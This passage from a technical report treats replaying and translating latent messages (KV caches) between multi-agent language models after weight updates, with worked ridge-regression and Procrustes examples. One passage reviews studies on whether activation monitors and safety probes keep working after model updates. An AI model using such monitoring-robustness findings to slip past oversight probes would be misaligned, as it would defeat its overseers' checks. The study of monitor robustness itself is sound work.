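The last term measures how closely the two outcomes vary together. With separate numbers, this term is zero and the variance is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. With shared numbers, the covariance is 0.14, which reduces the variance to 0.09. The engineer would then need about 71 pairs of reruns instead of 291 reruns per arm. For failure rates of 80% and 40%, the reduction is smaller, from 20 reruns per arm to about 12 pairs.

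Most of this advantage disappears once the two runs diverge. If the edited coordinator writes a different fifth word, the random number that chooses its sixth word now applies to a different sentence. An extra tool call can use up a random number and shift all the later ones. The outcomes then become nearly independent, the covariance approaches zero, and the engineer again needs almost 291 reruns per arm. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test with the hosted model, 52 of 56 regenerated calls no longer had the same input as the original call, so each run had only about one call to compare.

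If each agent and tool had its own random stream, an extra draw by one wouldn't shift the random numbers the others get, but the text could still diverge. The benefit should be largest if the coordinator names the warehouse in its first word and explains why afterwards, because its choice then depends on a single random number.

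## Replaying old messages after the models have changed

The replays described so far use the same weights as the live run. Developers update models often, though, and may have retrained specialist B and the coordinator by the time the retailer asks about a late order. The stored cache will probably still load, because retraining usually doesn't change its dimensions, but the new coordinator may interpret the numbers differently.

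### Why a message depends on the weights

Suppose B's message is a pair of numbers. The old encoder writes (1, 0) when the southern warehouse can deliver on time and (0, 1) when the northern one can. The old coordinator uses the first number as its score for south and the second as its score for north.

Suppose retraining rotates this code a quarter-turn clockwise, so that B writes (0, −1) for south and (1, 0) for north. The coordinator's score for south becomes minus the second number, and its score for north becomes the first. The new system gives the same answer as the old one to every order. But if an engineer gives B's recorded message, (1, 0), to the new coordinator, it scores south 0 and north 1. The answer changes from "south" to "north", as if the update had fixed the fault, but only because the new coordinator applies the new code to a message written in the old one.

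### Four kinds of change

| What changed | Can the engineer replay the stored message? | What the replay shows |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Yes, exactly, if the receiver is the same | What happened in the original run |
| Adapter | Yes, through the old adapter or the new one | What happened, or whether the new adapter would have prevented the failure |
| Receiver | It may load, but the new receiver may misread it | How the new receiver responds to an old message |
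| Weights that change during the run | Only with the weights in use when the message arrived | What happened at that moment |

If only the encoder changed, the recorded message already contains everything the receiver needs from the encoder. However, any replacement message should also come from the old encoder, because swapping in one that B produced after the update changes both the content and the encoder version. To find out what the updated system would do, the engineer has to run the new encoder on B's original documents.

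Developers can replay a recorded message through both the old adapter and a new one, because the message is the input to either version. If the coordinator repeatedly answers "south" with the old adapter and "north" with the new one, the old translation contributed to the failure. This works only if developers built both adapters for the same sender and receiver. If they refitted the adapter because B's weights had changed, the new version is built to translate messages from the new B.

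When only the coordinator has changed, a replay can show whether the current version would make the same mistake with the same messages. The engineer should also replay messages from old runs that went well. If the new coordinator gets many of those wrong, it can't read old messages reliably, and its answer to the failed order is weak evidence. If the specialists have changed too, the new coordinator never receives old messages in normal use, so the replay doesn't show how either the old or the new system behaves. In LatentMAS, every agent is a copy of the same model, so the specialists always change with the coordinator.

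Agents that learn during a run need more storage. If the coordinator updates its weights after every order, a checkpoint from the morning doesn't contain the weights that processed B's message at noon. Saving all of Qwen3-4B after each of 1,000 updates would take 8 TB. Developers can reduce this with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the main weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA weights of a common size (rank 16) take about 12 MB when applied to two matrices in each layer, so saving them after each of 1,000 updates would take about 12 GB.

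Removing a message from such a run also changes what the coordinator learns and therefore how it handles later orders. The engineer can hold the later weights at their recorded values to measure the message's direct effect, or repeat the learning without the message to measure its total effect. Repeating the learning requires the training examples, their order and the internal state of the training software. No published study appears to have tried either method with latent messages.

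### Keeping the old system or running the new one

The most reliable way to explain an old failure is to keep every component that took part in it. If the planner, the three specialists and the coordinator each have their own 4-billion-parameter model, one version of the system takes about 40 GB, as much as the full caches from about 140 runs. Developers who have room to log caches therefore usually have room to keep the weights. Saving a new version every week would add about 2 TB a year. The adapters in *Latent Cache Flow*, a method for translating caches between models, take only 13 MB, compared with 956 MB for C2C.

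An exact replay also needs the original software and the same type of hardware. Cheng and colleagues documented both for their experiments. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did not fix the version of one important software library and could report only the version the cloud service offered after the experiments. Old software may contain security flaws, and keeping it may require hardware that the developer would otherwise replace. If the original hardware is gone, the old weights may still support a distributional replay.

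To find out whether an update prevents the failure, the engineer can run the whole new system on the stored inputs, without any old messages. If the new system reliably answers "north", the retailer knows this order would now go to the right warehouse. The engineer still doesn't know what caused the original mistake, or whether the improvement came from the specialists or the coordinator.

Developers could also design models so that updates don't change the message format. *ICaRus* (Woo et al., 2026) describes specialised models that can all use the same caches and are about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned models. With this design, an old cache would stay in the right format, although a retrained coordinator might still use it differently.

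### Fitting a translation between versions

If the old coordinator's weights are gone, the engineer can try to translate the stored messages into the new format. This requires examples of the same content in both formats, which the engineer can get by running the new encoder on the inputs that produced the stored messages.

Let each row of the matrix $X$ be an old message and the same row of $Y$ its new version. An engineer could use the two linear maps that Kaur and colleagues fitted between different models. Ridge regression chooses a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

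$$\|XW + \mathbf{1}b - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds $b$ to every row, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Let $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ be the matrices after subtracting the average messages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The solution is

$$W = (\tilde{X}^\top\tilde{X} + \lambda I)^{-1}\tilde{X}^\top\tilde{Y}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - \bar{x}W$$

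The Procrustes method permits only rotation and reflection when both formats have the same number of dimensions. It factors one matrix product by singular value decomposition and drops the middle factor, which contains the stretching:

$$\tilde{X}^\top\tilde{Y} = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W = UV^\top, \qquad b = \bar{y} - \bar{x}W$$

For the quarter-turn example, suppose the log contains the old messages (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their new versions are (0, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both averages are zero, and

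$$\tilde{X}^\top\tilde{X} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{X}^\top\tilde{Y} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Procrustes gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is exactly the quarter-turn. It translates B's recorded message from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the same matrix multiplied by 2/2.5, or 0.8, so the message becomes (0, −0.8). The new coordinator reads both as "south", but the ridge version is weaker.

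### How a translation can erase the fault

That weakening can be severe for unusual messages. In a simple rotation like this one, ridge regression keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the signal along a given axis, where $s$ is the sum of the squared values along that axis in the example messages. With $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 99% of the signal where $s$ is 100, but only 9% where $s$ is 0.1. If B's misreading of the timetable lies along an axis where ordinary messages have values near zero, the translation will remove most of it. The new coordinator might then answer "north", and the engineer would wrongly conclude that B's message didn't cause the failure.

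A Procrustes map preserves the strength of the signal but can reverse it. If every example message lies along the first axis, the examples don't determine whether the second axis was rotated or reflected, so the map could turn a message for the northern warehouse into its opposite.

Small differences between caches can contain the information that matters. *LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) compared agents that shared a base model but had different LoRA weights for their roles. When the agents processed the same text, their cached values had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one base model and 0.92 with another, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The parts that came from the role-specific weights had similarities of only 0.05 and 0.02. A translation could therefore reproduce almost the whole cache and still lose what was distinctive about B's processing.

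A good overall fit doesn't guarantee that the receiver will work well, either. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) used ridge regression to translate caches between models of different sizes. Fitting each map on 500 text passages took 47 to 87 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and the maps took up 4 to 12 GB. The larger model kept an average of 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy in four of six model pairs, but only 42% and 44% in the other two.

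The averages hid large differences between tasks. With caches from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the 70-billion-parameter version kept 94% of its accuracy at choosing how a passage continues, but only 18% on school mathematics. Across 12 maps, how well a map fitted the keys was almost unrelated to how much accuracy the receiver kept on the passage task. The similarity between attention-layer outputs with translated and original caches was a better but still rough guide, with a correlation of 0.57. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised the two worst pairs from 59% and 68% to over 90% on that task.

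The choice of test questions also matters, because a receiver that can read the question barely needs the cache. In Chen and colleagues' deletion tests, a receiver that could read the question scored 91.7% on school mathematics with all 288 groups of keys and values intact, and 88.3% with only 10. When it couldn't read the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. A poor translation could therefore pass a test on questions that the coordinator can read, then fail on warehouse orders, where the coordinator depends on the specialists' caches.

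Before relying on a translation, the engineer should test it on old runs that weren't used to fit it. Some of these runs should contain a known mistake of the suspected kind, such as a misread timetable. If the new coordinator doesn't repeat the known mistakes, its answer to the late order isn't evidence about B.

### How well old vectors work in updated models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have replayed a failed run's latent messages after the models were updated. The available evidence comes from experiments that partly resemble such a replay.

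*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whole caches. The study took eight pairs of models, each pair sharing a base model, and gave one model's cache to the other. On HotPotQA, the receiving model lost more than half of its normal score in most pairs. The sender was always the weaker model at the task, so part of the loss may come from the sender's poorer processing of the text rather than from an incompatible format.

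When Liu and colleagues reused the cache from one layer at a time, only about 11% of layers caused a large drop in quality. DroidSpeak therefore recomputes a block of layers with the receiver's weights and reuses the others, with little loss. This saves computation but is risky for replay, because recomputing the layers would erase any mistake B made in them.

Recomputation also needs the sender's hidden states at the layer where the block begins, so a log that contains only the KV cache isn't enough. In the first version of the paper, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that these states were up to twice the size of the KV cache for two smaller model families and four times its size for a 70-billion-parameter model.

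*Steering Awareness* (2025) more directly tests a vector from an old model in a new one. Researchers used LoRA to train a model to detect changes to its internal activations. The fine-tuned model didn't detect a perturbation calculated from the original model, but it did detect one calculated from its own activations. The vectors were predictions instead of recorded messages, but the result shows that a vector calculated for one version of a model may not have the same effect in the next.

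Other studies reuse linear probes after an update, which shows whether information is still in the same place but not whether a receiver would act on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect properties such as personal information in a prompt, then changed the models and kept the probes the same. Storing the weights with fewer bits reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests, compared with 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least that much in 57% of tests of the probes for personal information, but in only 8% of tests of the probes for requests a model should refuse.

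When Duan retrained a sample of the probes on the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still present but represented differently. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering half the loss or reaching an AUROC of 0.70. This is encouraging for translation, but a replay would need a map from the old activations to the new ones, and that map would have to preserve much more than one property.

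Tsatsos found that probes from the original models still worked after instruction tuning and training on about 800,000 examples from a stronger model. These updates rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a larger fall, about 0.08, after LoRA fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on just 256 examples. The models and training differed, but developers can't judge compatibility from the amount of training alone.

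A probe can keep working after a rotation because it uses only one direction in the vector, and changes at right angles to that direction don't affect its score. A coordinator uses many directions across many layers, so a rotation can probably disrupt it in more ways.

Changing the task can also make a channel useless. Gazzaev and colleagues found no detectable benefit when they reused their trained message modules on different tasks without retraining. The weights didn't change in that experiment, but the result suggests an engineer shouldn't expect a translation fitted on one kind of order to work on another.

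### When an outside company controls an agent

Suppose an outside company runs specialist C and sends C's caches to the retailer's coordinator. The retailer can record those caches as they arrive and later remove, swap or replay them without C's weights. It can't hash C's weights or rerun the old version of C after correcting the planner's message. If the company has since updated C, sending C the same closure notices again shows only what the current version would produce.

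Such an update could affect the coordinator without warning. The retailer could send C the same test document every day and compare the resulting caches. A large change would suggest new weights or code, while a tiny one might only reflect rounding.

If the outside company runs the coordinator instead, the retailer may be unable to replay anything. Kaur and colleagues distinguish agents that a platform hosts, whose internal states it can replace, from third-party agents, which it can influence only through written instructions. Telling a third-party coordinator to ignore B would be a poor substitute for removing B's cache, because the coordinator might not follow the instruction and the extra text could itself change the answer.

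The retailer's contract could require the company to keep each version for a fixed period and run replays on request, returning the answers without revealing its weights. The retailer would have to trust the company to use the right version, but it could partly check this by including successful runs with known answers among its requests.
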